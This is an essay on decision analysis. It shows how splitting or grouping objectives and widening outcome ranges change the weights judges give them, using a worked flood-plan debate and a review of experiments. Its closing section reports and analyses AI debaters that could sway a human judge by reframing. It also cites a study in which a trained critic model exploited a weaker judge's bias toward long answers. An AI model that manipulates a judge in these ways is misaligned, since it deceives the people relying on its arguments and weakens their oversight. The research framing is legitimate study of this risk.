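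Even a mild pull towards equal shares can matter when the grouping changes. Suppose the flood tree puts cost and nature under one heading, "burdens", and leaves safety on its own. With two headings, an equal share is 0.50. Safety's considered weight is still 0.35, so the halfway rule gives it 0.425 and leaves 0.575 for burdens. Cost makes up 0.615 of the considered weight under burdens. The judge moves this halfway to 0.50, which gives 0.558, so the final weight of cost is 0.575 × 0.558 = 0.321. Nature gets the remaining 0.254. Plan B wins by about 0.55 to 0.45.

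| How the judge sees the objectives | Cost | Safety | Nature | Value of the better protection | Winner and its total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered weights | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | 35 million | Plan A, 0.525 |
| Flat list | 0.367 | 0.342 | 0.292 | 37 million | Plan A, 0.513 |
| Cost alone, safety and nature together | 0.450 | 0.298 | 0.252 | 26 million | Plan A, 0.576 |
| Nature alone, cost and safety together | 0.323 | 0.302 | 0.375 | 37 million | Plan A, 0.510 |
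| Safety alone, cost and nature together | 0.321 | 0.425 | 0.254 | 53 million | Plan B, 0.552 |

An objective gets the most weight when it has a heading to itself. Safety's weight is 0.425 here, the same as when the flat list split it into lives and homes, because its equal share is one half both as two of four items in the list and as one of two headings in the tree. A debater arguing for Plan B could therefore gain as much by grouping the other objectives as by splitting safety. With this grouping, Plan B wins whenever the pull exceeds about 0.16, so the reversal doesn't need a pull as strong as one half.

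The table is consistent with experiments in which an objective gained weight when it appeared higher in the tree. Marttunen and colleagues describe the effect as two objectives getting more total weight at the top level than a single heading that contains them both. In the flood example, safety and nature together get 0.633 in the flat list but 0.55 under the heading of benefits. Jacobi and Hobbs attribute the effect to anchoring. Another explanation is that upper levels contain fewer objectives, which is also why an equal share is larger there in the anchoring model.

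Cost shows a similar difference in practice. In the cases that Marttunen and colleagues collected, its weight averaged 0.15 when it was a main objective and 0.10 when it was grouped under a broader one. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because the two averages come from different decisions, and analysts may have made cost a main objective when it mattered most.

### Labels and comparisons at the top

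Judges have to rely more on labels at higher levels of the hierarchy. In *Pivot-Linked Elicitation*, Huang and Brunelli (2026) argue that broad headings are often too vague for people to say precisely how much more one matters than another. Someone who ranks "environment" above "economy" is taking something like a political stance, even if the actual choice is between a slightly cleaner river and a very large expense. In top-down weighting, the comparison between two headings determines how every attribute under one trades off against every attribute under the other, even though the judge never compares those attributes directly.

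In the 124 profiles from real cases that included both environmental and economic objectives, the environmental ones had an average weight of 0.38 and the economic ones 0.22. Labels may account for some of the gap, because people often regard environmental goals as morally more important than money. But Marttunen and colleagues point out that many participants cared especially about the environment and few would have had to pay for the project. The costs at stake may also have been small. In one wastewater decision, for example, the savings from a cheaper system were too small to justify its environmental harm, so a low weight on cost could be reasonable.

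Stillwell and colleagues also asked participants to rank the three energy options as wholes, which let them compare people's weights with their choices. Groups that favoured different options gave broadly similar weights and ratings. The value model built from these answers fitted the overall judgments of people who favoured conservation but generally contradicted those of people who favoured nuclear power. Stillwell and colleagues suggest that a wish to give socially desirable answers, a failure to consider ranges, or both distorted people's weights. If they are right, a judge can state weights that sound admirable and still choose a plan that does not score best under those weights.

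Top-down weighting remains common. Huang and Brunelli list nine recent studies that applied versions of the best-worst method to more than ten attributes. Eight used a hierarchy, and six of those had branches of unequal size. Huang and Brunelli also warn that the result can depend heavily on a single comparison at the top. On the 1 to 9 scale, changing an answer from 1 to 2 doubles the weight of everything under one heading relative to everything under the other.

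That step is enough to decide the flood debate. Suppose the judge compares benefits with cost on this scale, then divides the weight of benefits between safety and nature without error. If the judge answers 1, cost gets 0.50 and safety gets 0.292, and Plan A wins. If the judge answers 2, cost gets 0.333 and safety gets 0.389, and Plan B wins. The judge's considered ratio is 1.5, halfway between the two, so the verdict depends on which way the judge rounds.

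## How weights fail to follow the range of outcomes

Splitting and grouping change the list of objectives but leave the ranges unchanged. When a range changes, a judge whose trade-offs stay the same has to adjust the weights. In experiments, people usually adjust them too little, and some don't adjust them at all.

Suppose the third flood plan from the earlier example costs 300 million instead of 180 million. When someone mentions this plan in the debate, the cost range grows from 40 million to 200 million. Plan A's cost score stays at 1, and Plan B's rises from 0 to 0.8.

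Because the range is five times as wide, the weight of cost should rise from 0.40 to 2.00 before rescaling. Rescaling then gives weights of 0.77 for cost, 0.13 for safety and 0.10 for nature. With these weights, Plan A still wins, by 0.817 to 0.798, and the better protection is still worth 35 million. But if the judge keeps the old weights, Plan B wins by 0.795 to 0.525, and those weights now imply that the same protection is worth 175 million. The third plan cannot win in either case, since it scores at most 0.60 with the old weights and 0.23 with the new ones.

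### The range sensitivity index

Most judges will do something between leaving the weights alone and adjusting them fully. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, studied how far people go, and their range sensitivity index (RSI) expresses the adjustment as a fraction of the required one. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, writes the index in terms of odds. The odds of a weight *w* are *w* / (1 − *w*), which is one attribute's weight divided by the combined weight of all the others, and

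RSI = (observed new odds − old odds) / (required new odds − old odds).

An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Someone who moves the weight in the wrong direction gets a negative index, and someone who overshoots gets more than 1.

Weights have to sum to one, so a weight of 0.40 can't become five times as large. The formula therefore uses odds, which have no upper limit. If values are linear and no other range changes, the required odds are the old odds multiplied by the factor by which the range grows. In the flood example, the old odds for cost are 0.40/0.60, or 0.667, and the range grows fivefold, so the required odds are 3.333, which correspond to a weight of 0.77. A judge who raises the weight of cost to 0.60 has covered more than half the distance from 0.40 to 0.77, but the odds are only 1.5, and the index is 0.31.

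Plan A still wins only if, under the new weights, the better protection is worth less than the extra 40 million that Plan B costs. If the judge keeps the ratio between safety and nature the same, the odds for cost must exceed 2.917, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.745 and an index of about 0.84.

### Experiments with stated weights

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) ran an early test in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?* They asked students to evaluate five apartments and five sites for a natural gas plant, each described by six attributes. The students weighted the attributes with SMART, then weighted them again after the range of one attribute had changed. In the apartment problem, for example, break-ins per year ranged from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. The instructions explicitly told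 the students to take ranges into account.

Twenty students produced 40 new weights, of which only one was correct. Nineteen moved in the right direction, 16 in the wrong direction and five stayed the same. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt calculated the required weights from each student's own scores for the levels, so curved values are unlikely to explain the errors. One student raised the weight of break-ins from 0.229 to 0.235 when the wider range required 0.402, which gives an index of 0.03. In the gas plant problem, the same student lowered the weight of environmental damage from 0.270 to 0.227 when it should have risen to 0.426, which gives an index of −0.20.

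The required changes were mostly small, and people rarely give identical weights when asked twice, so this variation could have hidden some real adjustment. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt therefore gave 69 other students a much simpler problem. Three cars differed only in gas mileage and heaviness, and the experimenter's own weights were 0.667 for mileage and 0.333 for heaviness. In the problem, someone then discovered a way to double every car's mileage. The ratio of the weights should rise from 2:1 to 4:1, making them 0.80 and 0.20. When asked whether the weights should change, 24 of 34 students said no, and five gave the exact answer.

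The remaining 35 students also got a hint that the experimenter presumably felt the same as before about any specific mileage. The hint didn't help. Thirteen students couldn't give weights that summed to one, and of the 21 who gave a usable change, 14 moved the weights in the wrong direction. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspected the hint was confusing.

Later experiments found more adjustment, but still too little. According to Monat, the index in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Gedenk and Sattler found the same mean in 2005, with values from 0.07 to 0.73.

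How much people adjust their weights depends heavily on how they are asked for them. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared direct rating, swing weighting and trade-off questions. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes one of the tasks, which concerned job offers with starting salaries from $25,000 to $35,000. Vacation ran from 10 to 20 days in one version and from 5 to 25 in the other, so the weight of vacation relative to salary should have doubled. This relative weight did not increase with direct rating. It came closer to doubling when people compared the salary and vacation swings, or when they lowered the top salary until the salary range mattered as much to them as the vacation range.

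Monat gives Fischer's index as 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-off questions. Fischer's explanation is that weights follow the range more closely when a question makes people compare differences in value across attributes. Trade-off questions consist almost entirely of such comparisons, while direct rating hardly requires them. A drawback of trade-off questions is that, in Fischer's experiments, they gave the most important attribute more weight than the other two methods did.

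None of these figures reaches the 0.84 that Plan A needs. The table applies them to the two flood plans after the third plan has widened the cost range.

| Amount of adjustment | Index | Cost weight | Implied value of the better protection | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.400 | 175 million | 0.525 | 0.795 |
| Direct rating | 0.12 | 0.497 | 118 million | 0.602 | 0.796 |
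| Mean of the 1993 experiments | 0.34 | 0.611 | 74 million | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Swing weighting | 0.62 | 0.699 | 50 million | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| Trade-off questions, highest figure | 0.78 | 0.733 | 42 million | 0.789 | 0.798 |
| Full | 1 | 0.769 | 35 million | 0.817 | 0.798 |

A third plan costing less than 300 million can also make a judge switch to Plan B. A judge who makes no adjustment switches once the third plan costs more than about 146 million. A judge with an index of 0.62 switches at about 160 million, and one with an index of 0.78 switches at about 193 million.

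Plans A and B are very close, but the options in many decisions are further apart. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt found that the students' mistakes would have changed few of their choices. A student's revised weights led to a different best option from the correct weights in only 3 of the 40 cases. A low index is dangerous mainly when the leading options are nearly tied, or when they hardly differ on an attribute with a large weight.

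The same insensitivity appears when people state an amount of money instead of a weight. Baron cites a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people said how much they would pay for car safety devices. They would pay only about 20% more for a device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000, though the first prevents three times as many injuries. If someone would pay $100 for the smaller reduction and $120 for the larger, the price of each 1-in-100,000 reduction falls from $25 to $10, and it isn't clear which price a government should use. In 1992, Keeney called insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake".

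### General and local importance

Someone who says that safety matters more than money may mean that it does in any decision. This is general importance, but a value weight measures local importance, which depends on the range of outcomes. Adding a third flood plan raises the local importance of cost but gives no one a reason to care more about money in general, so a judge who thinks the question is about general importance will give the same answer as before.

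Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt note that people can usually rank attributes by importance before they hear about any options. They suggest that people have a plausible set of options in mind and would change their answer only if that set changed radically. This would explain why most students in the car problem saw no need for a change. Stewart and Ely reached a similar conclusion in 1984, after asking people to weight the results of pollution control. They thought the weights expressed general attitudes rather than specific trade-offs.

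Monat adds that changing a weight can feel like admitting that one's values depend on the situation, which most people dislike. The correct weight can also look offensive. If every design for a bridge far exceeds the safety standard, the remaining differences in safety hardly matter, so safety should get a weight near zero. But safety is still vital to the person choosing the design, and giving it almost no weight seems like saying it is unimportant. Monat says these reasons are speculative and still need testing.

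They can't be the whole explanation. Goldstein found in 1990 that graduate students judging apartments changed their weights when the range of rents changed, and concluded that people do not keep to a general meaning of importance. People still adjust too little when they answer swing weighting and trade-off questions, which are about specific differences. Some of the remaining error probably comes from the difficulty of the task. Comparing five extra vacation days with a few thousand dollars is hard even for someone who fully understands the question.

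### Choosing without stating weights

The evidence is much less one-sided for judgments made without stating a weight, such as picking a flood plan. Beattie and Baron (1991) found no sensitivity to range in five of six experiments. Monat lists this result among the failures to adjust, while Baron describes it as good news.

They disagree because Monat treats the result as being about weights. In Baron's account, participants rated whole options that differed on two attributes, such as the price of a purchase and the travel time to the shop. Beattie and Baron used the ratings to work out trade-off rates, which should stay the same when the range changes. Baron's reading is better because he co-authored the experiments and his description matches what they measured. So these five experiments are evidence that people can be consistent across ranges when they judge whole options.

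The sixth experiment used leadership and interpersonal skills as attributes, with arbitrary scales that participants could not relate to anything they knew. The range did affect these judgments, which was reasonable because it was the only clue to what the numbers meant. But Mellers and Cooke (1994) found range effects even with familiar attributes, such as an apartment's distance from campus, and Baron could not fully explain the difference. Von Nitzsch and Weber found errors with both of their methods, but the errors were smaller when they estimated weights by regression than when people stated the ratios directly.

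Baron's own experiments suggest a related problem, that people judge a difference as a proportion of the total. In an example by Tversky and Kahneman, most people would drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but far fewer would do so to save $5 on a $125 jacket. Baron asked 53 people about trading money against travel time when buying a CD player or a television that cost three times as much. They valued an hour at about twice as many dollars when buying the television. Adding a 300 million flood plan raises the highest cost and widens the range of costs, so the extra 40 million for Plan B could look small for either reason.

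Economists have tested range effects with real purchases and real work. In *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, Somerville (2022) varied the prices of high-quality and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range led people to buy more. On average, people would pay around 17% more after an apparently irrelevant option was added to the choice set. Economists call this relative thinking, because a fixed difference looks smaller against a wider range. It corresponds to an index below 1, and in the flood debate it would help Plan B.

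A rival theory, called focusing, predicts instead that a wider range makes each unit count for more, because people pay most attention to the attribute on which the options differ most. The index would then be above 1. Under focusing, the 300 million plan would make the judge pay more attention to cost, which would help Plan A.

In *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of attributes determines which effect appears. They had 1,603 people rank four work contracts, knowing that they might have to carry one out. Two contracts were the same for everyone in a given condition, and one of these offered less work for less pay. The other two widened the range of either pay or work. When the contracts had only two attributes, 48.1% preferred the easier job when the range of work was wide and 47.3% when the range of pay was wide, so it made almost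 no difference which range was widened.

When each contract included two more kinds of work, the figures were 43.4% and 30.5%. A wide range of pay now drew people towards the higher-paying job, as focusing predicts. Bondi and colleagues then returned to two attributes, but offered a small bonus for answering within 30 seconds, and found a focusing effect of 9.5 percentage points. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein had earlier used a very similar two-attribute design and found relative thinking of about 10 points, so results for simple choices remain mixed.

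The effect of range also depends on how easy each attribute is to judge. In *Attribute Evaluability and the Range Effect*, Yeung and Soman (2005) asked 120 students to compare two handheld computers shown alongside four others, which had either a narrow or a wide range of both price and quality. The students rated their preference on a nine-point scale, where 9 meant they definitely preferred the more expensive computer. When price and quality were equally easy to judge, the range had no effect. When price was easier to judge, a wider range moved preferences towards the cheaper computer, from 6.27 to 4.53. When quality was easier to judge, a wider range moved them towards the more expensive one, from 4.73 to 6.27. Differences on the harder attribute seemed smaller in a wide range, while differences on the easier one hardly changed.

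Most people know what $200 means to them, but few know whether 40 million is a lot for a town to spend on flood protection. If Yeung and Soman's result carries over, the third plan should affect a judge who has never seen a public budget more than one who works with budgets every day. Even then, a judge with many objectives or little time may focus on cost instead. Range insensitivity is a well-supported prediction for a judge who states weights, but when a judge simply picks a plan, the experiments don't agree even on which plan the wider range would favour.

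### Fixed scales or swing weights

Monat proposes that if people won't change their weights when the range changes, analysts should keep the range fixed. The judge names a terrible price and an excellent one, from experience or imagination, and these become the ends of a global scale. The judge then gives ordinary importance weights. Adding or removing an option changes neither the weights nor the other options' scores. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had already suggested in 1978 that ranges might cover a plausible set of options instead of the available ones.

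Monat gives the example of a buyer who assigns price a weight of 0.70 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.10 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale, the $200 difference counts as the full range of price, so the cheapest car wins, even though the most expensive one is better on everything else. With an index of 0.62, the cheapest car still wins by 5.07 to 4.94, and the index would have to exceed about 0.63 to change the result. On a global scale from $12,000 to $20,000, the three prices score almost the same, so the most expensive car wins.

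Monat then tried both procedures on 42 graduate students and staff at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, using three similar cars priced within $200 of each other. With global scales and importance weights, everyone's answers ranked the best car first, the middle car second and the cheapest last. With local scales and swing weights, 98% favoured the best car, but 14% ranked the cheapest above the middle one. In a similar experiment with televisions, 23% ranked the last two in what Monat considered the wrong order. The two procedures did about equally well with electric guitars, where few people gave price a high swing weight.

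Among people whose two sets of answers agreed about the cars, price had a median swing weight of 0.11. Among those whose answers disagreed, the median was 0.33, close to the 0.36 they gave price in general. This second group apparently answered a question about $200 as if it were about the overall importance of price.

These experiments are weaker evidence for global scales than the percentages suggest. Monat deliberately chose options with nearly equal prices, which is where local scales do worst. The "wrong" ranking could also be reasonable, since the middle car cost $100 more than the cheapest for one more mile per gallon and one more point for style, and some buyers might rather keep the $100. The global procedure makes this preference almost impossible to express. On the typical scale in the experiment, $100 was worth 0.077 points out of ten and the extra style was worth a full point.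 To rank the cheapest car above the middle one, even a buyer who cared nothing about fuel economy would have to give price 13 times the weight of style.

A global scale also needs endpoints, and people choose very different ones. The worst price that participants named for a car ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (Steele et al., 2008) shows that in any method that adds up weighted scores, including AHP, the choice of scoring scale can change how the options rank if the weights stay constant.

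Suppose the cost scale for the flood plans runs from 0 to 400 million, so the two plans are a tenth of the scale apart, and the judge gives cost a weight of 0.40 and safety a weight of 0.35 based on their general importance. Plan A gains 0.040 from its lower cost. If Plan B's better protection covers a tenth of the safety scale, Plan B gains 0.035 and Plan A scores higher. If the judge imagines a slightly less terrible flood as the worst case, so that the same protection covers an eighth of the scale, Plan B gains 0.044 and scores higher. Monat answers that people already have suitable scales in mind when they talk about importance and that an analyst only has to bring them out, but admits that nobody has yet confirmed this. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights for an "intuitive range" were no better than weights for other ranges, though Monat objects that their intuitive ranges were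 really local ones.

Defenders of swing weights think the right response to under-adjustment is to ask about the range directly. A presentation from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describes swing weights as covering both the importance of a measure and the effect of its range. Fischer's results support asking directly, since the index was about five times as high with swing weighting as with direct rating. Fischer also favoured local scales because the actual options may be almost indistinguishable on a global one.

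Analysts can combine the two approaches by fixing a wide scale in advance and then asking for swing weights on it. This does not correct for the range twice, as Monat objects, because the score gives an option's position on the scale and the weight gives the value of the whole scale, so each enters the calculation once. On a cost scale from 0 to 400 million, with safety and nature as before, the flood judge's consistent weights are 0.870 for cost, 0.076 for safety and 0.054 for nature. Plan A wins by 0.679 to 0.668, and adding a 300 million plan changes none of these numbers. However, the judge has to decide how much a swing of 400 million matters when the two plans are only 40 million apart.

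## When a new description should change a judge's weights

In experiments on splitting and ranges, people's trade-off rates often change with the description of the decision. This doesn't by itself show that they are making a mistake. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, call both effects biases, meaning systematic departures from the answer that a formal rule gives. But they also list overlooking an important objective as a bias, and their remedy is to prompt people for more objectives. So a debater who divides safety into lives and homes could be causing a splitting bias, or could be correcting a judge's failure to consider one of those objectives.

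The argument that the judge is making a mistake has three premises. The plans are the same under both descriptions. The new description adds nothing relevant that the judge had not already considered. The judge already had a trade-off rate between cost and safety, and only new information could justify changing it. If all three are true, the rate should stay the same. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) calls this requirement description invariance and treats it as a basic assumption of rational theories of choice.

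The premise that the plans are the same is usually safe, but Baron mentions an exception. The options people considered can affect how they feel about the outcome. Winning $80 may be disappointing if the first prize was $160. A third flood plan could matter in this way if residents would resent losing it, but not if nobody wanted it. The other two premises are easier to challenge.

### Consequences the judge had forgotten

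Splitting an objective may remind the judge of something that matters, even if it adds no information about the plans. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list their objectives for choosing an MBA programme. The students then saw a master list of 28 objectives and ticked all that applied to them. The 62 students who completed the task ticked 13.6 on average but had thought of only 6.0 of these themselves, and 71% had failed to list at least one of the five they later ranked highest.

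More time did not solve the problem. In another of these studies, 28 students looking for a summer internship had a week to think, and they still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave the missed objectives an average importance of 6.8, against 7.4 for the ones they had thought of. An objective that Bond and colleagues had planted, mentoring other employees, got only 2.9, so the students weren't simply approving whatever they read. Keeney also interviewed 12 executives at a software company, who on average named 36% of the 39 objectives in their combined list. The group later agreed that the full list described what the company wanted.

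Omissions like these could justify the extra weight an objective gets when it is split, but the students rated importance without seeing any ranges, so their ratings are not value weights. Bond and colleagues also had no direct evidence that the omissions led to worse decisions.

An accurate reminder can also mislead if it covers only one side. Suppose the flood judge values Plan B's better protection at 35 million but has forgotten the families who would spend a year in temporary housing after a flood. Sparing them that year is worth another 10 million to the judge, which raises Plan B's value to 45 million, above its extra cost of 40 million. But the judge has also forgotten that building Plan B would close the main road for two years, which the judge would pay 10 million to avoid. Reminded of both, the judge would value Plan B at 35 million and choose Plan A, but if reminded only of the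 families, the judge would choose Plan B and think they were better informed than they were.

Naming a few forgotten items may not help people remember the rest. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports an experiment in which students given headings such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits" listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for students given a blank page. Students given four sample objectives listed about 10.5 after an adjustment for the samples, which was not reliably more than 9.2. A debater who spells out the parts of safety is supplying samples, though the opposing debater has good reason to mention the road.

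When two debaters add objectives, the list may become too long. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues, in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, note that people who decide alone tend to forget objectives, while large public decisions tend to accumulate too many, partly because stakeholders add objectives that favour the option they prefer. They warn that many minor objectives can then override the important ones.

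### Ranges that explain an unfamiliar scale

A range can be informative too. In Baron's example, a teacher grades an exam on a curve. The difference between 30 and 40 points is a third of the range if scores ran from 20 to 50, but only a sixth if they ran from 0 to 60. A student who cares about the final grade should value those ten points half as much in the second case.

In such cases, the judge is right to leave the weight unchanged. If the value of a point, *c*, is inversely proportional to the range, *R*, then *c* = *C* / *R* for some constant *C*. The weight before rescaling, *c* × *R*, therefore equals *C* for any range, and the correct range sensitivity index is 0.

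In Beattie and Baron's sixth experiment, the range was a similar clue to what the arbitrary scales meant. Experience with an attribute may remove the need for such clues. Baron cites a study of hypothetical car purchases in which the range had no effect except in one experiment with novice buyers. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that traditional consistency principles assume the context of a choice conveys nothing relevant, although people in experiments often face unfamiliar options.

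This defence is much weaker for attributes that people understand. Price is one of the most familiar attributes, yet Somerville found that price ranges changed what people bought. In the flood debate, the judge may learn from a 300 million plan what flood works can cost, but the value of 40 million depends on what else the town could do with the money.

Protection is different if the debaters measure it on an engineer's index where Plan A scores 62 and Plan B scores 71. A third plan that scores 95 would be some evidence that nine points is a modest gain. Converting the index into consequences, such as the number of homes flooded in a century, would be better still. The judge would then no longer need the range to interpret the scores, and any further effect of the range on the judge would be hard to justify.

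A speaker's choice of words can also be evidence about the plans. If a neutral engineer lists lives and homes separately, the judge may reasonably infer that the plans differ a lot on both. A debater assigned to defend Plan B would list them separately whatever the facts were, so the judge learns little from that choice.

### Weights that may not exist before the question

Slovic objects that the judge may have had no trade-off rate before somebody asked for one. He borrows a story from Tversky and Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research on preferences fits the third umpire best.

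Some of his evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers two bets. One had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

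The same thing happens when people trade money against lives. In an experiment Slovic describes, 67% of people choosing between two road safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. It is hard to say which result reveals how much people value a life.

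If the judge forms a rate only when asked for one, a debater who splits safety into several objectives has not distorted anything, and statistical corrections like the one by Jacobi and Hobbs have no underlying preference to recover. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, make a related criticism of economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them.

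But people probably don't construct their preferences from nothing. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that research on constructed preferences may have gone too far, because lasting dispositions also strongly influence what people choose. The flood judge may be certain that the better protection is worth between 20 and 80 million, but have no settled view of where in that range its value lies. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, argue that rational people can have incomplete preferences like these. Since the extra cost of Plan B falls within the judge's range, neither verdict would contradict anything the judge firmly believes.

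### Criticising weights without knowing the true ones

A judge can construct a weight badly even if there is no true weight. McKenzie and colleagues see no problem with constructing a preference, as long as the person does it reasonably.

One objection to inconsistent weights is that they can cost money. Under the halfway rule, the flood judge valued the better protection at about 37 million when safety was one item and about 52 million after it was split into lives and homes. Suppose the town has built Plan A, and a contractor offers to upgrade it to Plan B's level of protection for 50 million, describing the benefit as lives and homes. The judge accepts. The contractor then describes the same benefit as safety and offers the town 40 million to undo the upgrade, and the judge accepts again. The town now has the protection it started with and 10 million less. Lichtenstein and Slovic showed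 that people who persisted in their inconsistent answers about bets could repeatedly lose money this way without ever playing the bets.

Mandler (2025) replies in *The Rationality of Choice* that people with incomplete or inconsistent preferences can avoid such losses by keeping what they have unless an offer is clearly better. A judge with no settled view between 20 and 80 million would refuse both of the contractor's offers. But a judge who has to choose between two plans may have no existing plan to keep, and the verdict could then depend on which debater's wording the judge read last.

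Slovic wants the process of constructing values to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness, so he does not consider every construction equally good. He quotes a description of analysts as "architects, working to build a defensible expression of value". Weights that depend on whether safety is listed on one line or two do not meet that standard.

There is some evidence that people want to remove inconsistencies once they see them. Baron asked 58 people to compare health conditions in sets of three, such as having a splint on a finger, a hand or an arm. Someone who thinks the finger splint is half as bad as the hand splint, and the hand splint half as bad as the arm splint, should think the finger splint is a quarter as bad as the arm splint. When people rated each pair separately, their answers were inconsistent by a factor of about 2.2 on average. The factor fell to 1.6 when they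 answered all three questions again on one screen, and to 1.4 when the screen also showed a consistent set of suggested answers.

People didn't have to accept the suggestion, though some may have copied it to save effort. The result fits Keeney and Raiffa's observation, which Baron quotes, that people are usually less sure of some answers than others and can become consistent without giving up anything they feel strongly about.

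### Splitting and double counting

Splitting an objective is different from counting the same thing twice. Lives and homes are separate consequences, and a consistent judge might divide safety's weight of 0.35 into 0.25 for lives and 0.10 for homes. But suppose a debater lists both protection of homes and lower repair bills for those homes, and the judge cares about damage to homes only because of the bills. The two items then measure the same damage. If the judge gives each of them 0.10, safety's total rises to 0.45. After rescaling, cost has a weight of 0.364 and safety 0.409, and Plan B wins by 0.523 to 0.477.

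The splitting effect produces inconsistent weights from a sound list, whereas double counting is a fault in the list that the judge should fix by removing an item, even though each weight may be accurate. Double counting can be hard to spot when one item is a means to another. Taller flood walls matter only because they protect lives and homes, so they should get no weight of their own. Bond and colleagues point out that people differ about what counts as a means, since some students want knowledge for its own sake and others only for a higher salary. The judge can check whether one item would still matter if the other did not change.

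### Telling an argument from a reframing

Reframing means redescribing objectives or ranges without adding information about the options. To distinguish it from a legitimate argument, the judge can first ask whether the new description includes a consequence they had not considered. A judge who was already thinking of homes has no reason to raise safety's weight when a debater lists them separately. If the judge had not considered the displaced families, raising the weight is justified, but only by as much as sparing them is worth, and the judge should still trade cost against nature at the old rate. If a debater changes a range, the judge can ask whether the new range helps explain a scale they could not interpret.

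The judge should then compare both descriptions and see whether the new weight still seems right. A judge who returns to 0.35 after noticing that safety had always included homes was probably responding to the layout. Keeping the higher weight is less informative, because the judge may just be reluctant to change it again.

It also matters whether the judge accepts the trade-offs that the new weight implies. After the split, the judge's weights imply that the town should pay 50 million for the better protection, and the judge may not agree when someone puts it that way. A judge who kept the old weights after hearing about the 300 million plan would have to accept paying up to 175 million for the same protection. It is safer to present the trade-off both as a choice and as a figure to fill in, because people in the road safety experiment answered so differently in the two forms.

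The answers can conflict. A judge may learn of no new consequence but still keep the higher weight while considering both descriptions, and be willing to pay the 50 million. A critic would need a true weight to show that this is a mistake, so it is better to accept that the judge has changed their mind. If the judge can't decide between 37 and 52 million, the plans are too close to call, and a verdict for either one would depend on the description.

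## How AI debaters could shift a judge's weights

A debater who understands how descriptions affect weights could win the flood debate without saying anything false or telling the judge anything new about Plan A or Plan B. A debater trained to win might do the same without anybody having planned it. The argument goes like this:

1. The verdict depends on the judge's weights.
2. The judge forms or revises those weights during the debate.
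3. Descriptions of the objectives and ranges move the weights.
4. The debaters choose the descriptions.
5. Training a debater to win rewards whatever wins, whether or not anyone intended it.
6. The opposing debater does not fully undo the effect.

The verdict depends on the weights whenever each option is better on something the judge cares about, but this only matters if the options are close enough for a plausible change in the weights to reverse the result. Nobody knows how often AI debates will concern choices like this. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, expect some will, since they list "navigating subjective value judgments and tradeoffs" among the tasks that lack correct answers to train on and most need methods like debate. Debaters write their own speeches, so they decide how to describe the choice.

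There is good evidence that people settle their weights while they discuss a decision. Montibeller (2018), in *Behavioral Challenges in Policy Analysis with Conflicting Objectives*, describes a two-day workshop in which food safety experts ranked categories of dried food for two United Nations agencies. They started with two criteria, trade and the burden of disease, and agreed on two more during the discussion. In another project, British officials gave clearly different weights to four effects of animal disease, but the final tool gave each 25% because unequal weights would have been hard to justify politically. A judge who has to defend a verdict in public may feel the same pressure to weight criteria equally, in which case whoever chooses the criteria also determines how much weight each one gets.

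The experiments on splitting, grouping and ranges support the claim that the way objectives are described changes the weights people give them. The evidence is stronger for people who state weights than for people who only choose between options. People may also use these effects on purpose. Montibeller warns that policy makers sometimes add an objective because it favours a "pet" option, or adjust the weights to suit one, but Montibeller and von Winterfeldt found only anecdotal evidence of this.

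The evidence about training debaters comes from kinds of persuasion other than shifting a judge's weights. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play two roles, a solver of maths problems and a critic who argued that the solution was wrong, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, though nobody had asked for this, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think exploiting the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the players. With a limit on critique length, the judge stayed reliable for much longer than when the solver trained without a critic.

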